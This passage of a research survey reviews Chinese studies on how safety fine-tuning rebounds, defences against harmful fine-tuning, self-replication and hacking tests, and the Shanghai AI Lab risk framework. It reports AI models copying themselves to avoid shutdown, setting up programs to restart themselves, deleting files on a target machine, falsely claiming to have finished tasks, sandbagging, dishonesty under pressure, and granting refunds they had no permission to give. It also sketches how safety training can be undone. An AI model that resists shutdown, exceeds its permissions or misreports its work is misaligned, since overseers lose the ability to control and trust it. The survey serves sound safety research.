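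In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower, levelling off as the models neared their pre-trained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in models with more pre-training and, among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, in the larger ones. A further test on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed elasticity.

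This doesn't obviously fit the theorem. In the spring analogy, a larger alignment collection should make a stiffer spring and so lose less, yet the models trained on more safety examples declined faster. Elasticity also works in both directions. When Ji and colleagues trained models on negative examples first and positive ones afterwards, the models rebounded from the negative training too, so bad behaviour added by fine-tuning may be as shallow as good behaviour.

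If the result holds for the best current models, developers can't assume that safety training will last in an open-weight model, because someone could undo it with a few hundred harmful examples, which are easy to collect. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pre-training data so that the model reverts to less dangerous behaviour, but they acknowledge that this is expensive. They also warn that better methods for reversing alignment would change the balance of risks in releasing model weights.

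Other researchers have not always found elasticity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested for it by varying the pre-training data and later giving the finished models ordinary, harmless training in new skills. Whatever their pre-training mix, the models generally stayed as misaligned or as well aligned as they were before the extra training. Both results can be right, since Ji and colleagues' main experiments used data chosen to reverse the earlier training. But their theorem covers any small addition of new data, and the 2026 result looks like an exception to it.

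### A rival explanation from Tsinghua

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the rebound, in which the variety of the safety data matters as well as its amount. They define a model's alignment score as the probability that it gives an acceptable answer, and work out how each step of fine-tuning changes that score. The change depends on a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case the rebound force is

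$$F = -\pi^{+} \sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-} \sum_j (\tilde{\pi}^{-}_j)^2$$

Here π⁺ is the chance that an answer turns out acceptable, and π⁻ is the chance that it turns out unacceptable. Each sum measures how concentrated the choice of the next word is within one of these two kinds of answer. The sum equals 1 if the word is always the same and 0.1 if the choice is spread evenly over ten words.

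A model might answer acceptably 90 per cent of the time and have bad answers that begin in ten equally likely ways. If all its acceptable answers begin with the same word, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they also begin in ten equally likely ways, the force is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker. A model that has learned one stock refusal should therefore lose its safety training sooner than one that has learned many ways to refuse.

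To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to deliberately varied styles. The models trained on varied answers reached higher safety rates. After further training on harmful answers, the models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster, even when they started at the same safety level. The same happened when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This could be one reason harmless fine-tuning damages the safety of some models but not others.

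In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a model towards some behaviour, reversed the training until the model scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round of training had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. Elasticity alone doesn't explain this, because a model that had simply returned to its original state would have kept nothing to speed up the relearning. The effect also applies to bad behaviour. After harmless training had repaired a broadly misaligned model, a few steps of malicious training made it misaligned again.

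That finding complicates safety testing, because two models can give equally safe answers while one is much easier to corrupt. Huang and colleagues recommend varied alignment data and audits that examine more than behaviour. Their experiments support the theory only indirectly, because nobody can measure the two forces in a large model. They also caution that the theory covers fine-tuning on limited data and may not hold at industrial scale.

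### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

Some university researchers are trying to stop harmful data from damaging a model during fine-tuning. Many companies fine-tune models on data that customers upload, and a customer can hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for these companies to use. Most of the researchers work at South China University of Technology, and one is at Sun Yat-sen University.

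Their method uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one word or symbol, usually the first in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measure how strong the sink is in each head when a harmful question comes with a harmful answer, and subtract its strength when the same kind of question comes with a refusal. They call the difference *d*, and add a penalty for heads in which it is positive:

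$$\min_w \; f(w) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

Here, f(w) is the ordinary training loss on the customer's data, |H| is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The company needs its own sample of harmful questions, with both harmful answers and refusals, to calculate *d* at each step.

After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples without a defence, a model gave unsafe answers to 15.1 per cent of malicious instructions. The figure rose to 27.6 per cent when a tenth of the examples were harmful. Liu and colleagues report that Surgery lowered the harmful score by an average of between 5.46 and 11.42 per cent compared with six earlier defences, with similar accuracy on the customer's task. They tested it on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

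The explanation for why Surgery works is less well supported than the result. With one of the earlier defences, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data increased from zero to half. Liu and colleagues also switched heads off to see which ones caused harm, but they contradict themselves when they write in a heading that disabling the positive heads reduced harm and then write below it that harm increased.

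*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the elasticity theory to the same problem. It focuses on training examples that differ sharply from the answers the aligned model would give, on the grounds that these do most to trigger a return to pre-trained behaviour.

Surgery protects a model only while the company controls the training, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave out the penalty. Another team at South China University of Technology designed its 2025 method, Self-Degraded Defense, for open-weight models. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the developer trains the model to give harmless but irrelevant answers to dangerous questions, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks how to build a bomb. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model to comply with such questions, its general ability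 to follow instructions should break down, so it would be bad at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones. Legitimate users might also run into trouble if harmless fine-tuning ever had the same effect.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen, so that the model can't explain it even if its refusals fail. Many methods only make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, and the knowledge may still be in the model. In 2025, researchers at Peking and Tsinghua universities proposed a stronger method called metamorphosis representation projection. According to AI Safety in China, it changes the model's internal representations with a projection, a mathematical operation that discards some of the information and can't be reversed, just as an object's full shape can't be worked out from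 its shadow. The researchers tested the method on school science subjects and on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and reported better results than with the alternatives.

They also reported that retraining could not bring the knowledge back, a bold claim given other methods' results. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers tested well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had originally answered 50.98 per cent of 255 held-out WMDP biology questions correctly. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on the other 1,020 questions, trying a range of learning rates, which set how much each training step changes a model. None of the methods prevented the models from relearning the material. An irreversible projection prevents anyone from recovering the discarded information from the projection itself, but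 an attacker with the weights can still teach the model the same facts from outside data.

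## What have university tests of dangerous behaviour found?

Since 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have been testing whether open-weight models can copy themselves to another computer without human help. These are probably the best-known Chinese tests of dangerous AI behaviour, but they aren't typical. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, the testing body CAICT observed in November 2025 that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

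Researchers test a model's ability to do something dangerous by telling it to do so in a sealed environment and checking whether it succeeds. They test its tendency by giving it a harmless job in which the dangerous act would be convenient and checking whether it resorts to that act unasked. Most of the university results concern ability, so they are good evidence of what a model could do for a criminal but much weaker evidence of what it would do on its own.

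### Fudan's self-replication studies

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines replication fairly strictly. With no human help, the AI system had to create and start a copy of itself that could do everything the original could and would keep running if someone shut the original down.

A language model only produces text, so the researchers connected each model to an agent scaffold, a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The scaffold also made the model plan three steps ahead each time. To count as self-replication, the copy had to include both the model and the scaffold.

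In the 2024 study, Pan and colleagues told two models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, to replicate on the computer they were already running on. Each model had ten trials. Llama succeeded in five and Qwen in nine, and neither refused. In three trials, Llama failed to identify what a working copy needed. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model after identifying a possible conflict between programs.

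In a larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open-weight models from developers including Microsoft, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They excluded closed models such as OpenAI's o1 because a copy would still rely on OpenAI's servers and would stop working if OpenAI switched them off. This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off virtual computer that the system requested through a login service. The researchers supplied the login details but left some necessary software for the system to find and install. They counted a trial as a success if the copied model and scaffold were both running in the new container and answered a greeting.

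Eleven of the 32 models replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general test of ability, tended to replicate more often (the correlation was 0.694), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded.

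Ten trials per model is a small sample. A model that can replicate itself one time in ten will fail all ten trials about 35 per cent of the time, so some of the 21 models that never succeeded may also have had the ability. Pan and colleagues are also careless with some details. They give the number of successful systems as 11 in some places and nine in others, and they say they chose Qwen2.5-72B for further experiments because it had the highest success rate, although they report that two other models did better. These errors don't undermine the main finding, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

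The further experiments come closer to testing a tendency. In one, Qwen2.5-72B read a notice that a new version would replace it and that the old one would be shut down for good. It had instructions to keep the system operating and preserve its running processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to replicate, but the notice gave "self-replication risk" as the reason for the upgrade, and an order to keep a system running is close to an order to copy it. In another experiment, the target machine had too little disk space, and the system deleted files there to make room.

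Researchers explicitly told the models in the 32-model test to replicate. The instruction "prevent yourself from being killed" comes from a single run with one model, which responded by setting up a program to restart itself. Some press coverage has mixed these experiments up. *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming*, a summary of a WIRED article (2026), wrongly describes the 11 models as replicating after prompts such as the one about being killed.

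### Copying with and without permission

The Fudan researchers asked the models to copy themselves, provided somewhere to put the copy and did nothing to stop it. A model escaping from a developer would have a much harder time. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four abilities: getting the weights out, installing them elsewhere, obtaining money or computing power, and staying out of human control afterwards. The seven frontier models tested were good at renting computers. They failed completely at faking an identity check, and they struggled to get weights past realistic protections and to set up copies that would last.

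Pan and colleagues reply that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities, and that most accounts of the danger treat them as such. Users already give AI agents access to other machines for convenience, for example to manage servers, and an agent may come across a password in a file it reads. The researchers themselves gave the order to replicate to control the experiment, and a criminal could give the same order. They also criticise OpenAI and Google for testing isolated sub-tasks with scaffolds whose details the companies did not publish. In their view, such tests can miss what a model can do in a better set-up.

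This is a good answer to the narrow question of whether a model can install a working copy of itself. Models weaker than the ones OpenAI and Google had rated as low-risk could already do so in 2024. It is less convincing as a defence of the first paper's title. The red line in that title comes from a statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists, who wrote that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Fudan systems had approval, and the login details were a form of assistance. AISI's approach has the opposite weakness. A model that fails a necessary part of the job probably can't do the whole job, but one that passes every part may still be unable to combine them.

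Later tests gave the models less help. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models would replicate without being told to, and over half of 21 models showed a tendency to do so, as AI Safety in China reported. In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which agents had to break into the target computer before they could copy anything to it. The abstract gives success rates of 6 to 19 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, 33 per cent for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and 81 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was copying Qwen's weights rather than its own. Euronews (2026) pointed out that Palisade had planted the security flaws itself.

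In June, a team in Toronto released an AI worm into a simulated company network of 33 machines, and it copied itself to about 62 per cent of them within a week, according to Live Science. In an Anthropic study in October, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in a simulation in four out of five attempts, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战* (2026). Anthropic also ran a model of about 26 billion parameters on 15 cheap television boxes linked together, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which is almost useless in practice. Anthropic warned that small, freely available models may be months away from spreading across household gadgets (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

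Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese company Qi An Xin, told Science and Technology Daily that the danger was real in the long run, but that such worms currently have very limited means of spreading and don't yet need to be treated as a serious threat. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet seen a complete malicious program of this kind. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI getting out of control by itself. Palisade's researchers concede that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

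The Fudan group was therefore early, and largely right, about the ability. In its first paper, the group also warned that AI systems might "form an AI species" and collude against people, but neither its own trials nor later ones offer much support for that.

### Tests of hacking and biology

Pan also worked on *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding test of AI agents' hacking ability. It uses two sets of targets, both built at Fudan in isolated environments. The web targets are 15 real applications containing 110 security flaws, some never made public. The network targets are eight imitation company networks with 156 internal machines, and an agent has to spread from an entry point to the machines behind it.

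In a typical web task, the agent receives only the address of an application. It has to explore the site, find a page that an ordinary visitor would not see, and show that a flaw there lets an outsider do something the owner meant to forbid. On an easier setting the agent learns which pages have flaws, and on the easiest it also learns the type of each flaw. An automatic checker looks for evidence on the target itself, so an agent gets no credit for merely claiming success.

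Liu and colleagues tested six systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through the company's coding agent Codex, did best, solving 16.1 per cent of the web tasks (about 18 of the 110 flaws) and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, the scores rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. The system still missed two thirds of the web flaws with this help, so finding the right page was only part of the difficulty. The agents also set off decoys and lost track during long sequences of steps, and their results varied from run to run.

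Those scores leave out some of the more worrying results. Agents found real flaws that were not part of the test, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for making images with AI. Some agents also reworked their attacks to get past a machine's security software.

An earlier test, PACEbench, had more reassuring results. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory created it, and *AI Safety in China #24* summarised it in late 2025. In one of its harder tasks, an agent must work out which of several machines it can attack, then carry out the attack from start to finish. Seven frontier models solved some of the simple tasks with a single flaw but did much worse with several machines. None got past real defences such as web application firewalls, which filter out malicious traffic. The researchers concluded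 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

By June 2026, agents' results in AgentCyberRange had already cast doubt on that conclusion. But the two tests don't show a trend, because they used different models, and a firewall in front of a website is a different obstacle from security software on a single machine.

Tests in biology have to work differently because many of the relevant models don't produce ordinary text. Protein models such as ESM3 learn from the sequences and structures of known proteins, and scientists use them to design new ones. SafeProtein, by researchers at Peking, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities with colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, has a test set of 429 laboratory-confirmed toxins and viral proteins. For each one, the testers try to get the model past its safety filters and check whether the output recreates the harmful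 protein's sequence or structure. AI Safety in China reports that up to 70 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

Seventy per cent is the highest rate, not the average, and scientists already know the proteins in question. A successful attack shows that the filters failed, not that the model can invent a new toxin, and somebody would still have to make the protein in a laboratory. Another team at Zhejiang University has trained models to avoid harmful proteins, using a database that links them to safe ones, and reports that the models became safer and remained useful.

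### What a score says about a released model

A success in one of these tests is usually more informative than a failure. An agent that has verifiably broken into a machine can do so, at least under those conditions. A failure may only mean that the scaffold was poor or the testers gave up too soon. Models can also underperform for reasons unrelated to ability. AISI saw some models claim to have completed tasks without taking any action, and others refuse to continue after noticing that their environment was simulated.

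The scoring rule can change a result just as much. AISI counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would pass about 65 per cent of the time. This is a sensible measure for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it exaggerates the danger when the first failed attempt would raise the alarm.

High scores can also come from memory. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested AI agents that probe computers for weaknesses on three practice machines whose solutions are on the internet. It warns that solving one of them does not prove that an agent reasoned its way there. Fudan's use of unpublished flaws made this less of a problem for the models tested in 2026. But Liu and colleagues have put their complete dataset online, so developers of later models may include it in their training data.

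How well a test score reflects the danger of a released model depends on how the developer releases it. Testers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Anthropic had done this in the cases covered by Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding left a supposedly sealed test connected to the internet, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise. Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have blocked this. If people can reach a model only through the developer's own service, a score measured without safeguards therefore overstates what they could do with it. Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the same score is a better guide to the danger of that model.

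A model's test score can go out of date after release, because users fine-tune the model or build better scaffolds for it. Concordia AI's monitoring platform and CAICT both test models already public, which can reveal dangers that a developer missed. The Llama model in Fudan's first study had been available since July 2024, about five months before Pan and colleagues reported that it could copy itself.

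## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory measure and limit frontier risks?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published what is probably the most detailed Chinese proposal for deciding which test results, such as a finding that a model can hack a computer or copy itself, should delay or stop a release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the laboratory a non-profit, though it runs on public funds and lacks the independence from the state that many Western non-profits have. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the working group that drafts China's AI safety standards.

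Foreign specialists take the laboratory's safety work seriously, partly because they recognise the methods. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's tests had become more like British and American ones in the risks they cover and the methods they use. The researchers run many of their tests on Inspect, open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Zhou sat with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international report on AI safety.

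### The AI-45° Law

The laboratory's guiding principle comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). On a graph of a model's safety against its capability, a 45-degree line means that safety improves exactly as fast as capability. The paper recommends that developers keep their models close to that line, but despite the name "law", no government enforces this. Zhou made a similar argument to Chinese officials and companies in the CAC's magazine in 2026. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he complained that companies build models first and add safety guardrails later.

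Whether a line sits at 45 degrees depends on the units of its axes. If a developer measures capability by exam marks and safety by the share of harmful requests a model refuses, ten points on one scale have no natural equivalent on the other, and stretching either axis changes the angle. The angle also doesn't specify how far safety may fall behind, or for how long, before the developer must stop work on a model.

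The laboratory's researchers had to choose units for their first large set of tests, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For capability, they rescaled each model's score *s* on each benchmark:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among the models they tested. They then averaged the results, giving equal weight to general ability and knowledge of the relevant field. Capability scores therefore range from 0, for a model that came last on every benchmark, to 1, for a model that came first on all of them. Adding a stronger model to the group would lower the other models' scores even though those models hadn't changed.

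The researchers scored safety in the hacking tests as 1 minus the share of tasks that the model solved. More capable models tend to have lower safety scores, so safety doesn't rise with capability along a 45-degree line. The researchers describe an "inherent trade-off" between the two.

That same month, another team at the laboratory reported the opposite. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model of the same name that handles both images and text and reasons through problems before answering. After the model's initial training, the team used a method called SafeLadder, which applies large-scale reinforcement learning in stages. Verifiers guide the learning by checking the model's answers against several principles. Safe RLHF, the Peking University method, instead limits a single measure of harm.

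The team also added techniques that work while the model is in use. The model can search for information and reflect on what it finds, separate value models steer its answers, and users can correct its written reasoning. The team reports gains in both safety and general reasoning and concludes that the two can improve together. It also found that more efficient reasoning helped with safety.

Both findings can be right because the two teams define safety differently. The verifiers reward a model for behaving well, while the hacking tests measure what it can do when told to attack. A model that gets better at hacking therefore automatically receives a lower safety score, even if its developer never lets the public use it. SafeWork-R1 is evidence that safety training needn't make a model less useful, but one model isn't enough to show that safety will keep pace with capabilities.

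### From a risk to a zone

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers of general-purpose models to follow. Under the framework, developers first identify risks that could spread quickly and seriously threaten public health, national security or social stability. It sorts these risks into four categories, and the laboratory's tests cover three of them: misuse, loss of control and systemic risks.

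The next step is to analyse each risk in three parts. The deployment environment is where the model operates and what it has access to. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model would need to be able to do. For example, a model that can find software flaws is more dangerous when a hostile state connects it to a private store of unpublished flaws than when a student runs it in a sealed practice environment.

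Developers then set two limits. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, such as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A yellow line marks a threat scenario that could lead to such an outcome, and serves as an early warning. Under *Towards AI-45° Law*, a model below its yellow lines needs only basic testing, while one above them needs more rigorous checks and safeguards.

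The test results put a model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. A developer can release a green-zone model normally but must keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The developer of a red-zone model must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

### Hacking, step by step

Shanghai AI Lab set numerical yellow lines for cyber offence, so readers can follow this risk through the whole procedure. The researchers divided it into "uplift", where AI helps a human attacker, and "autonomy", where AI carries out the attack itself. They considered several environments, from anonymous criminal servers to a secret state facility. For the uplift test, they chose as the threat source a person with modest skills who uses an AI agent to attack known flaws. The capabilities they examined were knowledge of computer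 security and general skills such as coding and reasoning.

The uplift test was CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges from hacking contests. Each requires the player to break into a system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. The agent had a Linux computer with hacking tools, internet access and a description of each challenge containing only the essentials. It had one run at each challenge, with up to three answers and a limit of 30 messages.

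The researchers tested autonomy with an early version of PACEbench that had 15 scenarios. Nine contained a single flaw, three involved several machines, one required a chain of attacks, and two included a firewall. These groups made up 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent of the total score, and a model passed a scenario if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

A model would cross the yellow line if it solved more than 40 per cent of CyBench (a safety score below 0.6) or scored more than 50 per cent on PACEbench (a safety score below 0.5).

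| Model | CyBench success | Safety score | PACEbench success | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 25.0% | 0.75 | 13.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 22.5% | 0.78 | 41.7% | 0.58 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.5% | 0.78 | 38.3% | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-32b, with reasoning | 17.5% | 0.83 | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| *Yellow line* | *40%* | *0.60* | *50%* | *0.50* |

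All 18 models stayed within the safe green zone. Qwen-3-32b solved 17.5 per cent of the CyBench challenges with its reasoning switched on, up from 5 per cent with it off. Most of the challenges that any model solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes. On PACEbench, harmless machines among the targets confused many agents, and no model completed the chain of attacks.

How reassuring this is depends on where the researchers drew the lines, which they proposed only after seeing the results. The PACEbench line seems high for an early warning, because a model could break into every single-flaw target and every multi-machine network and score exactly 50 per cent, without crossing it. The CyBench result is also less certain than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten of 40 challenges, and if the 40 are a random sample of such challenges, its true success rate could plausibly be from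 about 14 to 40 per cent.

Shanghai AI Lab's report is inconsistent about whether any model has crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. The abstract says none has, but the chapter on hacking concludes that frontier models may have. The researchers describe the thresholds as a preliminary reference. They have no test for the red line, which is the ability to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks, so their finding that no model had crossed it was a judgement about how far models were from it. They write that existing benchmarks are too unrealistic for such a test, and that the final decision should involve security experts as well as automatic scores.

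### The thresholds beside Western ones

The basic design resembles the safety policies of leading Western companies. The laboratory intended its yellow line to complement policies such as Anthropic's, which link stronger safeguards to greater capability. The American evaluation group METR has compared the policies of twelve companies, most of them American. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. It also lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, much like the laboratory's red zone.

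Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, by comparison, sets its threshold at a model that would "substantially contribute" to a listed threat scenario. Meta commits to developing or releasing such a model once it has put safeguards in place and validated them. Deciding what counts as substantial takes judgement. The laboratory's threshold of solving more than 40 per cent of CyBench is easier to apply because anyone can check the result, but it is less closely tied to harm, since nobody has worked out how much real damage a model just above it could do.

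Open-weight models are a harder problem for the framework. METR found that company policies include measures to stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights, but these measures don't help once the developer has published the weights. Thirteen of the 18 models in the July 2025 tests had open weights. The framework calls for controlled deployment in the yellow zone, but developers can't control the deployment of an open-weight model after release. They therefore have to test these models before release for the zones to have much effect.

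### What the two rounds of tests found

The July 2025 tests covered models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Version 1.5 of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and updated five of the seven risk areas. It covered 13 newer models, though not every experiment used all of them. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and models from most of the leading Chinese developers.

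| Risk area | Zones in July 2025 | New findings in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green | Best model scored 33.5% on a larger PACEbench |
| Biology and chemistry | Most models possibly yellow | No new tests |
| Persuasion | Most models yellow | Models changed another model's stated opinion in 82 to 99% of attempts |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little flawed training data made models more dishonest |
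| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario with scarce resources and threats of termination |
| Collusion | No zone | No new tests |

The overview table in the 2025 report coloured each experiment by zone, but the 2026 table only lists the experiments and marks the new ones. This makes it hard to assign the newer results to zones. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 33.5 per cent on PACEbench would be below the old yellow line, but Liu and colleagues had by then expanded the test from 15 scenarios to 32 and changed the weights.

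**Cyber offence.** GPT-5.2 came second on the larger PACEbench with 28.0 per cent, and Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model with 19.0. Some models earned partial credit for chained attacks, but none finished one. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their table lists one success each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1, and the total scores include these successes. Without them, Claude's total would be about 27 per cent. The discrepancy matters because earlier failures against firewalls were a main reason for thinking that models posed little threat in real attacks.

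Liu and colleagues also tested a defence in which one AI agent attacks a system and another repairs the flaws it finds. By the fifth round, the defender succeeded in 90 per cent of cases without breaking the service it was protecting. When agents instead cooperated on the repairs, the service stopped working in as many as 60 per cent of cases.

**Biology and chemistry.** In one of the 2025 tests, a model had to find a deliberate mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. Human experts found 38.4 per cent of these mistakes and OpenAI's o4-mini found 45.1 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 per cent and the experts scored 79.0. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, but said that a firmer claim would need more detailed study. The researchers used automatic question sets as a cheaper substitute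 for a direct test, which would compare how well people do laboratory work with and without a model's help.

**Persuasion.** In 2025, researchers had models debate nine controversial topics with people and found that more capable models were generally more persuasive. The new results in 2026 come from two experiments in which models tried to persuade another model, one to reverse its opinion and the other to influence its vote. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate in the opinion experiment, at 82.2 per cent, and the highest in the voting experiment, at 94.4 per cent. This suggests that persuasiveness isn't a single quality for which a threshold could be set. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to people, since chatbots learn in training to go along with whoever is talking to them.

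As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose training models to resist persuasion. They used 9,566 records of human behaviour to teach two small Qwen models to hold their positions. They report that the average change of opinion fell by 62 per cent in the smaller model and 49 per cent in the larger, though the individual results for the smaller model average out to a fall of about 60 per cent. This training could protect AI agents from manipulation by other agents, but it does not stop a model from manipulating a person.

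**Deception.** The 2025 tests measured whether models would contradict their own apparent beliefs under pressure, and whether they would hide their abilities when prompted to. Dishonesty under pressure was common, and more capable models weren't reliably more honest. Models that followed instructions well were also better at underperforming on request, which is evidence that they can hide their abilities but not that they tend to.

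In the 2026 experiments on where dishonesty comes from, Liu and colleagues trained four open-weight models on ordinary instructions mixed with flawed medical answers. Dishonesty rose noticeably even when the flawed answers made up only 1 per cent of the data, and it spread to questions unrelated to medicine. Cleaner data reduced the effect but didn't remove it. However, 1 per cent was the lowest share reported, and the discussion gives no figure for the control group, which had no flawed answers. Some of the change may therefore have come from the retraining itself.

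The 2025 tests for **uncontrolled AI research** compared how models behaved, and how they rated the safety of their own answers, when they had reason to think somebody was watching and when they did not. This is narrower than the name suggests, which is AI systems improving themselves without supervision. The researchers put every model in the green zone, although some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception.

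The 2026 tests fit the name better because the agents in them change over time. In one experiment, agents kept a memory of actions that had earned good feedback and consulted it in new cases. A customer service agent might learn that refunds please people and start giving them without permission. In customer service, GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe choices without these memories to an unsafe choice in every case with them. Most of the other models changed just as sharply, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choices in any of the four fields. The experiment had only 40 cases in total, and another AI model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged which choices were unsafe.

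A larger experiment used 371 cases in which an agent found software online that contained malicious code. After the agents had begun to expand their own collections of tools, they used the software between 82 and 95 per cent of the time. A written warning that protects one model may not protect another. A reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe cut the rate from 95 to 3 per cent for Gemini-3-Pro, but only from 88 to 83 per cent for Doubao, and it did not reduce the rate for ByteDance's smaller Seed-OSS model.

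Liu and colleagues also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite their own memories and settings. The researchers then tried to trick them with hidden instructions on web pages. Time on the network did not appear to make the agents less safe.

**Self-replication and collusion.** A few reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication in 2025. In 2026, Liu and colleagues added a scenario that tests whether models spread or try to survive when resources are short and they face repeated threats of termination. This comes closer to testing tendency than most of Fudan's trials do. To test collusion in 2025, the researchers had groups of agents cooperate in fraud. They assigned no zone for collusion because the danger depends on how many agents interact, which a single model's scores can't capture.

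Version 1.5 appears to be the laboratory's latest report in the series. Its tests ended on 31 January 2026, and newer models have since shown higher risk. In August, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Who decides, and who has to listen?

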